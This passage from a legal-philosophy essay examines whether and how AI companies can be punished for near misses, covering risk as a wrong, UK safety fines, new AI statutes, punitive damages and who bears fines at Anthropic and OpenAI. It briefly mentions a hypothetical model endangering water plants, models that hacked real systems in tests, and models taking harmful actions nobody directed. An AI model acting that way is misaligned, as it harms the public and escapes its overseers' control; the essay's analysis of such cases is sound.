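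Alexander and Ferzan base desert entirely on that choice, and their account was written for people. In *Retributivism Refined*, a review of their book, Simons explains that they always require conscious awareness of the risk and think only the last act of creating the risk should suffice for liability. The drunk driver meets both conditions himself, since he knows he has been drinking and he turns the key. In the laboratory, the directors had at least some awareness of the danger, but they could have cancelled the release the next morning. The engineer who typed the command made the danger irreversible, and she may have known nothing about it.

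One way to join the two is to say that the directors did enough by voting, because they expected the engineer to obey. That would make the directors culpable, as Manuel Velasquez would want. To make the laboratory culpable, a retributivist has to treat it as a single agent that was aware of the risk through some of its people and acted through others. So anyone who thinks desert depends only on choice and wants to punish a company for a near miss relies entirely on arguments like Philip Pettit's and Kendy Hess's.

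It is also hard to say how much punishment the laboratory deserves. Alexander and Ferzan judge a person by the risk he believed he was taking and his reasons for taking it. Suppose the safety team put the chance of a disaster at one in 100, while the directors, who had read only the summary, put it at one in 10,000. A person normally has one estimate at a time, but the laboratory has two. The directors' estimate guided the decision, so it seems the better measure of what the laboratory chose. But then the laboratory could lower its punishment by leaving risks out of summaries, unless the habit of doing so is itself part of the recklessness.

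Moore's emotional evidence is also weaker here. If companies cannot feel guilt, he can't compare how guilty the laboratory would feel after a near miss and after a poisoning. He could compare how angry other people would be, but the experiments on how people judge companies suggest that some of their anger after a near miss would be at harm they had imagined.

### Whether risk wrongs the people exposed to it

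Perhaps the people near the treatment plants were victims after all. Bowen's *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’* (2022) describes a woman who creeps into her sleeping housemate's room, points a revolver at her and plays Russian roulette. The gun does not fire, and the woman never plays again. The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argued in "Is Risk a Harm?" (2003) that being put at risk is itself harmful. People don't want to be at risk, and on some theories of well-being, a person whose desires go unmet is worse off, even if she never finds out.

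Critics say this argument fails whichever desires it relies on. If it relies on people's actual desires, it fails because people often want things that are bad for them. If it relies on the desires they would have if they knew everything, the risk disappears, because the housemate would know the gun was not going to fire. Bowen thinks Finkelstein can escape by asking what the housemate would want if she knew the odds but not the outcome. He still concludes that risk is harmful in at most a small range of cases. If the housemate later lost sleep or bought a lock, those would be real harms, but they would come from learning about the game. Since everyone agrees that the game was morally significant, Bowen argues that its significance must come from something other than harm.

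John Oberdiek, a legal philosopher, thinks imposing a risk on someone wrongs her by limiting her autonomy. As the legal review site Jotwell describes his argument, the risk closes off some of her options, just as setting traps where she might walk limits where she can go, even if she never steps on one. The reviewer objects that once someone has pulled the trigger of a gun and nothing has happened, the victim's options are back where they were. Another contributor imagines a woman sitting in a chair. A gun aimed at the chair takes away one option, staying put, while a device that would kill her if she moved takes away every other option. On Oberdiek's account the device seems the greater wrong, but if she plans to stay in the chair, the gun is much worse for her.

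A retributivist doesn't need to settle whether a risk of harm is itself a harm, because on her view punishment requires a wrong, not a harm. In Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Beth drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, who never notices her. Rowe writes that on several plausible accounts Beth wrongs Adam, and treats whether she also harms him as a further question. Adam could fairly say that she had no right to risk his life to save a taxi fare.

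This helps with companies, because we can describe the wrong without knowing what the laboratory felt, if anything. Its practice of cutting every warning to two pages exposed millions of people to danger without good reason. Oberdiek (2017) argues in *Imposing Risk* that the risks of modern life call for moral assessment because people create most of them and impose them on others, and companies create many of the largest.

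But a retributivist also requires a culpable mind. A carefully run laboratory could expose people to the same danger through a defect that nobody had reason to suspect, and it would not deserve punishment. Treating risk as a wrong explains how a near miss can have victims, but it does not show that the company is culpable. Someone who accepts Elise Bant's or Hess's view of companies may find both the wrong and the culpable mind in the same practice, since a laboratory that keeps a procedure it knows to be unsafe has imposed the risk and accepted it.

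Companies also tend to spread risk across many people. Suppose the release had a one-in-1,000 chance of poisoning the water of three million people and killing 3,000 of them. Each resident then faced a one-in-a-million chance of death, whereas the sleeping housemate faced one in six. No single resident has much of a complaint, yet the laboratory should have expected its decision to kill three people on average. If the wrong consists only of what the laboratory did to each person, the retributivist must argue that three million tiny wrongs add up to a serious one. It is more convincing to measure the wrong by all the risk the laboratory knowingly imposed, which is how Alexander and Ferzan would judge its culpability.

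Private lawsuits seldom reach such cases. Adar and Perry (2023) document in *Negligence Without Harm* that courts and scholars often treat harm as a general requirement of tort law, and they quote Finkelstein herself as writing that tort law allows no damages "if no one has been harmed". US courts are split on claims by buyers whose product has a dangerous defect that has not yet hurt them. Scheuerman (2024) argues in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure* that these buyers should lose, because risk alone does not set back anyone's interests. Adler (2003), another sceptic, writes in *Risk, Death and Harm* that if harm is a precondition of liability, then imposing a risk in the purely statistical sense should be neither a tort nor a crime.

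### The Science Museum's cooling towers

British health and safety law punishes companies and other organizations for risk alone. Hansard (1989), the record of parliamentary debates, records a minister saying that the Science Museum in London faced a charge after inspectors found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in two cooling towers, although nobody had caught the disease.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to avoid exposing the public to health or safety risks, as far as is reasonably practicable. The Science Museum in London, convicted under the Act over legionella bacteria in its cooling towers, argued that the prosecution had not proved any actual risk to the public. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in 1993. Lord Justice Steyn held that "risks" has its ordinary meaning, the possibility of danger, and that a narrower reading would badly weaken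 the Act, so prosecutors did not have to show that the bacteria had drifted into the street.

The offence requires no guilty mind. Once prosecutors have shown that the defendant exposed people to a risk, the defendant must prove that it did everything reasonably practicable to prevent it. In a 1994 case about a worker killed by a falling platform, the court held that British Steel could not escape liability by arguing that it had delegated its duties. The rule that defeated the Zeebrugge prosecution is therefore no obstacle here. The risk must be real, however. In 2008 the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a headmaster after a three-year-old jumped from playground steps, hit his head and later died in hospital, because ordinary childhood risks of that kind fell outside the Act. An AI laboratory's lawyers might argue that a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe also falls outside it.

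Judges in England and Wales consider culpability when they set the fine, following a guideline explained in the British Safety Council's *Sentencing for health and safety offences*. The judge first rates the offender's culpability from low, for minor failings or an isolated incident, to very high, for a deliberate breach or flagrant disregard of the law. She then chooses one of four harm categories, based on how serious and how likely the risked harm was. She must consider a higher category if the offence exposed a number of people to the risk or was a significant cause of actual harm. The company's annual turnover determines which table of fines applies.

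For a large organisation, with a turnover of at least £50 million, the worst combination of culpability and harm risked has a starting point of £4 million and a range of £2.6 million to £10 million. For one with a turnover below £2 million, the starting point is £250,000. If a large organisation risks the same harm with low culpability, the starting point falls from £4 million to £300,000.

The laboratory would do badly under this guideline, which treats ignoring employees' concerns as a sign of high culpability. Its fine would probably be higher than the table suggests, because the guideline gives no fixed range for companies whose turnover very greatly exceeds £50 million, as any leading AI developer's would. The British Safety Council's *Updated sentencing guidelines could see fines ‘significantly increase’* reports that an amendment in force since June 2025 makes it clearer that judges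 must go beyond the large-company range where a proportionate sentence requires it.

The guideline is close to a compromise between Moore's view and Alexander and Ferzan's. Most of the fine depends on culpability and the danger, and actual harm can raise it. Courts fined the gym company David Lloyd £330,000 over a near miss in 2016, after someone found a child in the water at one of its clubs. In 2023, after a three-year-old died in the pool at another club, a court fined it £2.55 million. The difference doesn't show how much judges care about results, because the company also had the earlier case as a warning by then, and it admitted to risks that had lasted more than six years.

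Under this system, a retributivist can accept a large fine for flagrant disregard more easily than she can accept some of the convictions. A company may be guilty merely because it cannot prove that it took every practicable step, even if nobody there noticed a danger. Alexander and Ferzan would say that such a company deserves no punishment. If they are right, the lowest fines are regulation imposed by a criminal court, while the highest are much closer to punishment for recklessness.

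### Fines under the new AI laws

Four recent laws allow fines against AI developers even if nobody is injured.

| Law | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 2 August 2026 | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
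| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the newest of these laws in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, write that it goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the audit requirement takes effect in January 2028, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

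For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum European penalty is $600 million, while the maximum American penalty for a first violation is about $1 million.

The European law also comes closest to penalizing a dangerous release itself. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce the systemic risks their models pose, and the European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to do so. The American laws mainly require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents and avoid misleading the public. The laboratory could publish a weak framework, follow it and release its model without breaking the California law. New York's legislature first passed a bill that would have prohibited releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million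 for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It later dropped that rule and cut the fines.

Whether a fine condemns a company depends partly on whether anyone has to find fault before imposing it. By this test, fines under Article 101 are partly condemnation, since the Commission must find intent or negligence and consider how serious the violation was. A retributivist would object only that negligence is too little fault to deserve punishment. But the Commission is a regulator, not a criminal court, and the same article lets it fine a developer for failing to hand over documents, which seems more like ordinary enforcement.

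The American laws also mix regulation with condemnation. A fine for filing an incident report a day late is regulation, because it enforces a rule meant to keep officials informed. But most people would condemn a developer for lying to the public about a catastrophic risk even if no statute prohibited it. New York and Illinois triple the maximum fine for repeat violations, which also suggests condemnation, since a price does not normally rise for repeat customers. However, a company could easily treat a $1 million fine as a price, even if the fine is meant to condemn.

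Applying these laws doesn't require a theory of corporate minds, since a company either published its framework or did not. That makes them practical, but a violation therefore proves little about whether the company was reckless. A laboratory that reported everything promptly and released the model anyway might deserve more blame than one that missed a deadline.

### Punitive damages for harm that could have happened

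Punitive damages are more openly meant to condemn. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *State Farm Mut. Automobile Ins. Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the majority wrote that condemning outrageous conduct is "a major role" of such awards. But a plaintiff normally must have suffered some loss to receive them. West Virginia's highest court ruled in 1982 that a jury could award punitive damages without awarding any compensation, and later reversed itself. Under the later rule, a man who fires into a crowd could owe punitive damages if he broke someone's glasses, but not if he caused no loss at all.

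Once a company has caused a loss, the harm that could have happened also counts toward its punishment. In the TXO case, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a $10 million punitive award that was 526 times the actual damages. Justice Stevens compared the award with what TXO's partner would have lost if TXO's scheme had worked, which the partner estimated at $5 million to $8.3 million. He thought the award acceptable even if the true figure was only $1 million. Only two other justices joined this part of his opinion. Justice Kennedy, who agreed with the outcome, complained that asking whether an award is excessive raises the question "excessive in relation to what?"

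The Court gave a fuller answer in *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996), when it struck down a $2 million award to a man whose new car BMW had repainted without telling him. The award was 500 times his loss. The Court told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the actual or potential harm to the plaintiff, and what civil penalties the law allows for similar conduct.

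In the State Farm case, an insurer refused to settle a claim against a Utah couple, the Campbells, and then told them to put their house up for sale. The jury awarded $145 million in punitive damages, and compensation that was later reduced to $1 million. The Court found the punitive award excessive and said that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. It allowed for exceptions where "a particularly egregious act has resulted in only a small amount of economic damages", which could describe the laboratory's case. It also listed reckless disregard for other people's health or safety as a mark of reprehensible conduct.

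The Court also objected that the Utah courts had punished State Farm for its policies across the country. The trial court had justified the award by calling the harm "minor to the individual but massive in the aggregate". The justices replied that courts should punish a defendant for the conduct that harmed the plaintiff, "not for being an unsavory individual or business". This reasoning makes it harder to argue that the laboratory deserves punishment for recklessness in its general practices, or for imposing a small risk on millions of people.

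In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people who are not part of the case. A smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer asked jurors to think of all the other smokers in Oregon who had died. Justice Breyer, writing for the majority, reasoned that the defendant has no chance to answer those smokers' claims, for example by showing that one of them knew the danger, and that the jury can only guess how many people were injured. He added that "potential harm" in the earlier cases meant potential harm to the plaintiff. But a lawyer may still argue that conduct which hurt nobody else "posed a grave risk to the public", as evidence of how reprehensible it was.

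Justice Stevens dissented because he thought punitive damages, like criminal sentences, respond to harm to the public. A retributivist who thinks that what people deserve depends on their choices should find his position more natural than the majority's. If the laboratory knowingly endangered a dozen cities, it deserves the same punishment whichever city's utility sues. The majority's worry about fairness still applies to some extent in a near miss. Another utility might have left its dosing controls open to anyone with the contractor's password, and the laboratory would want to prove that before paying damages for the danger there.

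These rules leave the town's utility with a modest claim, since nine times its $400,000 loss is $3.6 million. Its lawyers could ask for more by arguing that the model might have poisoned the town's own water and cost the utility tens of millions of dollars. They could tell jurors about the danger to the other plants to show how bad the release was, but the jurors could not add those cities' possible losses to the award. Even the ratio in the TXO case would yield only about $210 million. Weil's method would charge $80 billion for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, which is 200,000 times the utility's loss, so he would need the Court to rethink these limits or a legislature to create a separate charge.

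Some lower courts have been more willing to count potential harm. The law review article *State Farm at Three* criticizes several of them for relying on "dubious notions" of it, which let them approve large awards while appearing to keep the ratio in single digits. A defender of punitive damages for near misses might see these judges as trying to respond to danger under a rule based on harm.

The new AI laws could make large punitive awards harder to defend, because judges also compare punitive damages with the civil penalties for similar conduct. The laboratory's lawyers would say that California had considered dangerous AI and chosen a penalty of $1 million. The utility could answer that this penalty is for breaking publishing and reporting rules, and that no state has yet set a fine for releasing a model that the developer's own safety team had called too dangerous.

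## Who would pay if a frontier AI company were punished

Suppose a court found a way round these limits and ordered a frontier AI company to pay $10 billion in punitive damages. Critics of corporate punishment say that innocent shareholders would bear most of the cost. The largest owners of Anthropic and OpenAI include rival technology companies, the founders and a charity, so the cost would not fall only on savers and pension funds. Some of these owners choose the directors, and others cannot vote.

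### Anthropic's five kinds of share

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the registration statement that a company must file with US regulators before it sells shares to the public. It sold the shares at $83 each and listed them on the Nasdaq on 19 November (Anthropic, 2026). Trading opened at $111.50, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026). At the offer price, the existing shares were worth about $1.1 trillion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives a figure of $1.5 trillion if notes and options that could become shares are included.

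Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes five classes of shares. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each and a claim on the company's profits. Class N shares carry the same claim but no vote, and belong mainly to business partners such as Amazon and Google. The other three classes carry votes or powers but no claim on profits, so they lose no value when the company pays a fine.

Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold the only Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, holds the only Class T share and uses it to elect four of the seven directors. Other employees receive Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, explains that these votes depend almost entirely on how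 many ordinary shares an employee has pledged to charity. He reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

### Dividing $10 billion at Anthropic

After the offering, about 13.45 billion shares had a claim on the profits. If Anthropic paid the $10 billion from its bank account and its value fell by the same amount, each of those shares would lose about 74 cents. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, gives Amazon 1.94 billion shares and Google 1.77 billion. The founders kept about 1.67 billion between them, going by the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Dividing the award by ownership gives these approximate losses:

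| Holder | Share of the company | Loss | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.4% | $1.44 billion | No votes |
| Google | 13.2% | $1.32 billion | No votes |
| Seven co-founders | 12.4% | $1.24 billion | 61% of votes |
| Buyers in the public offering | 8.4% | $0.84 billion | 7% of votes |
| Employees, earlier investors and other partners | 51.6% | $5.16 billion | 32% of votes |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Nothing | Elects four of seven directors |

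The founders' 61 percent combines their special share with the Class A shares they own individually.

The last group of owners is very mixed, including venture capital funds and GIC, which invests Singapore's national reserves and has reportedly put $4.5 billion into Anthropic (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*). GIC's returns help to pay for Singapore's public services, so some of the cost of the award would fall on people there who have never heard of the lawsuit. The group also seems to include Anthropic itself, since Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that its wholly owned public benefit subsidiary received about 847 million shares.

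Because large institutions can usually remove a company's board, John Coffee doubted that shareholders are innocent. That argument fails for nearly everyone in the table. Class A shareholders together have 49.9 percent of the votes, as Financial Express points out, and that includes the founders' shares. Even a majority could not remove the directors whom the trust elects. Amazon and Google are not passive savers, but they gave up their votes, so Coffee's argument would have to rest on whatever informal influence they have as suppliers.

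The argument does work for the founders, who would each lose about $177 million from a $10 billion award. But they could reduce that loss without giving up control. They have made non-binding pledges to give away 80 percent of their shares. If they did, their combined loss would fall to about $250 million, and charities that had kept the shares would lose the other $1 billion. Each founder can sell or give away 98 percent of the stock he or she held at the offering before losing a say over the special share. At that point, the seven would together lose about $25 million and still have a majority of the votes.

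Because the trustees own no shares, they have no financial reason to hurry a release, which is a good quality in people who choose directors. But for the same reason, a fine gives them no financial reason to choose more careful directors. An economist who supports fines as a deterrent has to hope that the trustees care about the company's money, or its disgrace, for other reasons.

Google would lose $1.32 billion as a shareholder, but a fine would not change Anthropic's promise to spend at least $121.3 billion on Google's services by 2033, whether or not it uses them. Google also sells its Gemini models to many of the companies that buy Claude, so a fine that slowed Anthropic down might even leave Google better off.

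### A charity that appoints the board

OpenAI's ownership is simpler. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, a charity, held about 26 percent of the new company and Microsoft held about 27 percent. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. OpenAI has since sold more shares to investors, which will have reduced the older owners' percentages, so the following division is only a guide.

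| Holder | Share of the company | Loss | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $2.6 billion | Appoints the directors |
| Microsoft | 27% | $2.7 billion | Appoints none |
| Employees and other investors | 47% | $4.7 billion | Appoint none |

The body that elects most of Anthropic's directors would lose nothing, while the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints OpenAI's directors, would lose $2.6 billion. OpenAI's arrangement matches loss to control more closely, but the Foundation is a charity, so the award could leave it with less to spend on charitable work. In 2025 it announced plans to spend $25 billion, partly on curing diseases, and its loss would be about a tenth of that. The Foundation's directors would not lose anything personally. Nor would Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, lose anything as an owner, since he reportedly received no shares in the restructuring.

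A retributivist could say that the Foundation is less innocent than a pension fund, because it chose the people who ran the company, and nearly all of its directors also sat on the company's board. But the patients who would have benefited from its grants had no say in those choices. English judges face a similar problem when they sentence hospitals and charities for safety offences. Under their guideline, they should substantially reduce a fine if paying it would significantly affect the organisation's services. This rule wouldn't cover OpenAI, which is a business with a charity as an owner. A judge who followed the same reasoning might reduce the fine by a quarter, the charity's share of the company, but that would also help Microsoft and the other investors, because a court can't make the fine fall only on them.

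Founders also control the other large American developers while owning a minority of the shares. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60 percent of the votes at Meta and about 13 percent of the shares. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half the votes at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and somewhat more than a tenth of the shares. Elon Musk has a large majority of the votes at SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company xAI in 2026, but reportedly owns less than half of the company. At all three companies, most of a fine would fall on shareholders who could not outvote the founders.

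### Buyers who came later

A court could take years to punish a company. Anthropic has admitted that its models hacked real systems during tests in 2026. If a court punished it for that in 2032, many of the people who owned it in 2026 could no longer be owners.

Some of the company's owners have already sold shares. In April 2026 several insiders, including the chief financial officer, sold shares at $25.90 each in an offer, according to Financial Express. In November each founder sold about 3.4 million more for roughly $280 million. Employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading. Most other existing holders must wait up to 180 days and the founders up to a year, so by the end of 2027 everyone who owned the company during the tests will have been free to sell.

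Many of the buyers will not have chosen to invest in Anthropic. An index fund buys the shares on a list such as the Nasdaq 100, and Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that investors expected Anthropic to join such lists quickly. A teacher whose pension is in an index fund would then own a little of Anthropic because the company was large enough to be on the list.

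The break-ins were public before the listing, so the November price may already have reflected them, though not anything that only Anthropic's staff knew. The founders are the clearest exception to the complaint about timing, because each sold less than 2 percent of their shares and would still pay.

By the time a company is punished, its owners may include people it harmed, as happened with the Californian utility PG&E. Its equipment started a series of wildfires, including one in 2018 that killed more than 80 people, and the company went bankrupt. In the settlement, a trust for the victims received about half of its compensation in PG&E shares, which amounted to more than a fifth of the company. In 2021 the state's regulator penalized PG&E $125 million over a later fire, and victims of the earlier fires bore part of that penalty through their trust.

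### Ninety-three pages of risk

Buyers in Anthropic's IPO might seem to have accepted this risk. The company's filing spends 93 pages on 88 risks. The first is that its models have behaved in unintended ways and may do so again, "including by taking harmful actions that no user or third party directed". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also mentions possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anyone who read this and bought the shares could hardly claim to be surprised by a lawsuit over a model that caused harm on its own.

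But companies list risks partly to protect themselves. Under US securities law, buyers can sue if a registration statement is misleading, so lawyers include every danger they can think of. Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common. A list also doesn't give odds, so a reader cannot tell whether to pay $1 or $40 less for each share. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and makes the danger sound more ordinary than the company believes it is. If he is right, a careful reader would have come away less worried than the company.

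Few of the people who would pay are likely to have read the list. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company set aside up to 20 percent of the offering for individual investors. Their part of a $10 billion award would be at most about $170 million, or $74 for someone who bought 100 shares for $8,300. Everyone who bought later on the exchange, including the index funds, could do so without seeing the document.

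Accepting that a model may misbehave is also different from accepting that directors may ignore a warning about it. A bus passenger knows that buses crash but has not agreed to ride with a drunk driver. Anthropic's 88 risks do not obviously include recklessness by its own board.

However, a shareholder is not in the passenger's position, because the fine can only cost her money she chose to put at risk. Shareholders in any company consent in this weak sense, and the 93 pages add little to it. But according to the filing's cover page, the founders and the trust will control the company, and the directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. An investor who bought on those terms has a weak complaint if a court later takes money from the company for endangering strangers. She could fairly complain that the company broke its side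 of the bargain, but that complaint is against Anthropic's directors, not the court.

### Insurers and taxpayers

An insurer might pay part of the award, but US states disagree about whether anyone may insure against punitive damages. In 1962 a federal appeals court refused to make an insurer pay punitive damages awarded against a drunk driver. Judge John Minor Wisdom reasoned that insurers would pass the cost on in premiums, and society would end up punishing itself. California also forbids such cover. In 1999 its Supreme Court refused to let a windshield company pass on to its insurer the $1 million in punitive damages it owed an injured truck driver, even though the insurer could have avoided the award by settling the case. Delaware's Supreme Court held in 1986 that a policy may cover punitive damages. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies based in San Francisco, so a dispute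 with their insurers might begin with an argument over which state's law applies.

Several states that forbid insurance against punitive damages for a person's own misconduct allow it when an employer owes them only because of what an employee did. This distinction fits retributivism, since the employer may not deserve the punishment then. The exception would rarely help an AI company in California, where an employer owes punitive damages only if someone senior was at fault.

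Retributivists and economists have reason to disagree about whether insurers should be allowed to pay a company's penalty. If the company deserves its punishment, letting an insurer pay defeats the purpose and passes some of the cost to other policyholders, including more careful laboratories. But Cristian Trout and others who want insurers to supervise AI developers need insurers to be able to pay, because an insurer that will never have to pay has no reason to check what the developer does. The question may not arise often in practice, since the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident, as Anthropic warned in its filing.

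Taxpayers could pay a larger part than insurers. US companies can usually deduct punitive damages paid to private plaintiffs from their taxable profits, but not fines paid to the government. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, a sufficiently profitable company would recover up to $2.1 billion of a $10 billion award, and every loss in the two tables would shrink by about a fifth. The deduction is odd for a payment meant as punishment, and Congress could end it by changing the tax code.

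### Customers, staff and lenders

Whether customers would pay through higher prices depends on what the company is paying for. A single damages award for something that happened years ago does not make it more expensive to run a model tomorrow. If the company was already charging the price that earned it the most, raising the price would lose it customers and earn it less. AI companies may be charging less than that to win customers, and a large award might make them raise prices sooner. But a company with strong competitors, as Anthropic and OpenAI have, would find it hard to raise prices if those competitors did not.

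A company is more likely to pass a charge on to its customers if the charge grows with sales than if it is a single fine. In November 1998 the largest US tobacco companies agreed to pay the states about $206 billion over 25 years, with payments that depended on how many cigarettes they sold. The leading companies raised their prices by 45 cents a pack almost immediately, so smokers, many of them the victims, paid much of the bill. Trout's fee for each training run, or Gabriel Weil's damages once companies came to expect them, would work more like the tobacco payments, and hospitals that use the invented laboratory's model would pay more. An economist would accept this because the price would reflect the danger, but it would trouble a retributivist who had presented the charge as something the laboratory deserved.

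At 74 cents a share, an Anthropic engineer with 50,000 shares would lose about $37,000 on a holding worth more than $4 million at the offer price. She gained about 38 times that amount when trading opened on the first day. An employee who joined after the wrong would lose as much per share as the people who committed it. The award would be unlikely to cause many job losses, because Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised nearly $118 billion more, before fees, from the November share sales.

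Lenders and suppliers are paid before shareholders, so they lose only if the company cannot pay its debts. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Under Weil's method, the charge for a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would be $80 billion. Anthropic could pay that, though it is about as much as a year of those payments. It could not pay the $800 billion it would be charged if only one near miss in ten is discovered.

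If the company then went into liquidation, US bankruptcy law would require the liquidator to pay ordinary creditors in full before paying any punitive damages. Amazon and Google would therefore collect on their contracts before the plaintiffs received any punitive damages. Congress has, in effect, accepted the critics' objection for lenders, but it has no similar rule for employees. Their unpaid wages rank ahead of most debts, but their jobs and unsold shares have no protection.

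### What shareholders and staff have lost before

Shareholders often lose far more than the fine. In a 2008 article, the economists Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin studied 585 US companies that regulators had pursued between 1978 and 2002 for misstating their accounts. The legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. The economists estimated that the companies lost more than seven times as much in market value because investors and customers no longer trusted them.

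The size of the extra loss seems to depend on who the victims were. In a 2017 study of British financial companies, John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo found that reputational losses were nearly nine times as large as the fines and compensation when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors. When it had hurt third parties, they found no such loss. Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly had similarly found that when companies broke environmental laws, their market value fell by about as much as the legal penalties.

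If the same is true of AI, investors would punish a laboratory whose model cheated its paying customers, whatever a court did, and a judge who reduced the fine to protect a pension fund would spare the fund only a small part of its loss. The people near the invented laboratory's water plants were mostly not its customers, so after a near miss that endangered only them, the fine might be almost the only loss shareholders faced. The critics' complaint about spillover is therefore strongest in cases where the company would have paid almost nothing without a fine.

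Employees can lose a good deal too. Jung Ho Choi and Brandon Gipper found that ordinary workers at US companies that had committed accounting fraud earned less afterwards than similar workers elsewhere, and were more likely to leave. Most had no part in the fraud. But some of those jobs existed only because the fraud had made the company look healthier than it was, so the workers would probably have lost them even without a regulator's fine.

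The Deepwater Horizon spill shows how far very large losses can spread. In June 2010 BP stopped paying dividends under pressure from the US government. By a widely quoted estimate, it had been paying about one pound in every seven of the dividends from Britain's hundred largest listed companies, so pension funds across the country lost income. Most of what BP eventually paid went to cleanup and compensation, which even John Hasnas thinks shareholders should bear. The criminal fines and other penalties in its 2012 plea agreement came to about $4 billion, out of a total bill of more than $60 billion.

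## Sanctions aimed at the people or practices at fault

A fine on a frontier AI company costs its owners money, and most of them could not have stopped a reckless release. Someone who objects to fines for this reason could still look for a sanction that targets the people who made the decision or the practice that led to it. The table lists six such sanctions, ordered from those aimed at individuals to those aimed at the company as a whole.

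| Sanction | Who is meant to bear it | Who else is likely to bear it | What it leaves unpunished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal liability of officers | Officers who did wrong | Shareholders, if the company reimburses the officers | The company |
| Recovery of executives' pay | Executives whose pay rewarded the wrong | Hardly anyone | The company, and executives who are rich for other reasons |
| Fine paid in new shares | Existing shareholders | Staff who own shares | The company, and managers without shares |
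| Surrender of profits | Owners who gained | Owners who bought later | Recklessness that earned nothing |
| Monitor and ordered reform | Managers, who lose some control | Shareholders, who pay the costs | The original decision |
| Ban on developing further models | The company | Staff, customers, investors and suppliers | The individuals responsible |

### Suing or prosecuting officers

Florida filed a civil suit on 1 June 2026 asking a court to hold Sam Altman personally liable, alongside OpenAI, for "reckless and willful conduct" (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). The state alleges that he personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production and pushed out one model, GPT-4o, without enough safety review. It wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, plus triple and punitive damages. Attorney General James Uthmeier thinks the penalties could come to billions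 of dollars, according to LBC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over AI safety*. OpenAI replied that it works continuously to strengthen its safeguards.

Florida could win without showing that Altman was reckless. Under its consumer protection law, a violation is "willful" if the defendant knew or should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive, so carelessness is enough. In its gross negligence claim, Florida alleges something closer to recklessness, a conscious disregard for people's lives and safety. A retributivist would therefore need to know which claims Altman had lost before deciding whether he deserved to pay more than compensation.

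Other plaintiffs have named executives. Michael Lines seeks damages from Altman in the *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), alleging that OpenAI's ambition to dominate the market nearly killed him. In *Shakespeare v Anthropic* (2026), a copyright case, the defendants include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his co-founder Benjamin Mann. By contrast, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which concerns the Hugging Face attack, lists two OpenAI organisations as defendants and no officer, though it leaves room for 100 defendants the state has yet to identify.

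Don Blankenship is one of the few American chief executives to have gone to prison over a danger to workers. In April 2010 an explosion at a West Virginia coal mine owned by his company, Massey Energy, killed 29 miners. Prosecutors charged him with conspiring to break mine safety rules and with misleading investors about safety, but not with the deaths. He had received regular reports of violations at the mine, and prosecutors played the jury phone calls he had recorded himself. In 2015 the jury convicted him of the conspiracy and acquitted him of the other charges. The judge imposed the maximum sentence, a year in prison and a $250,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction and approved an instruction that let jurors treat reckless disregard of the rules as willful.

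This is close to what a retributivist wants, because the man who set the company's priorities knew about the danger and served the sentence himself. But conspiring to break the safety rules was only a misdemeanor, while the charges about investors could have brought decades in prison. The evidence against him was also unusually good, whereas a prosecutor at the invented laboratory would have only a two-page summary and the directors' recollections of how they understood it.

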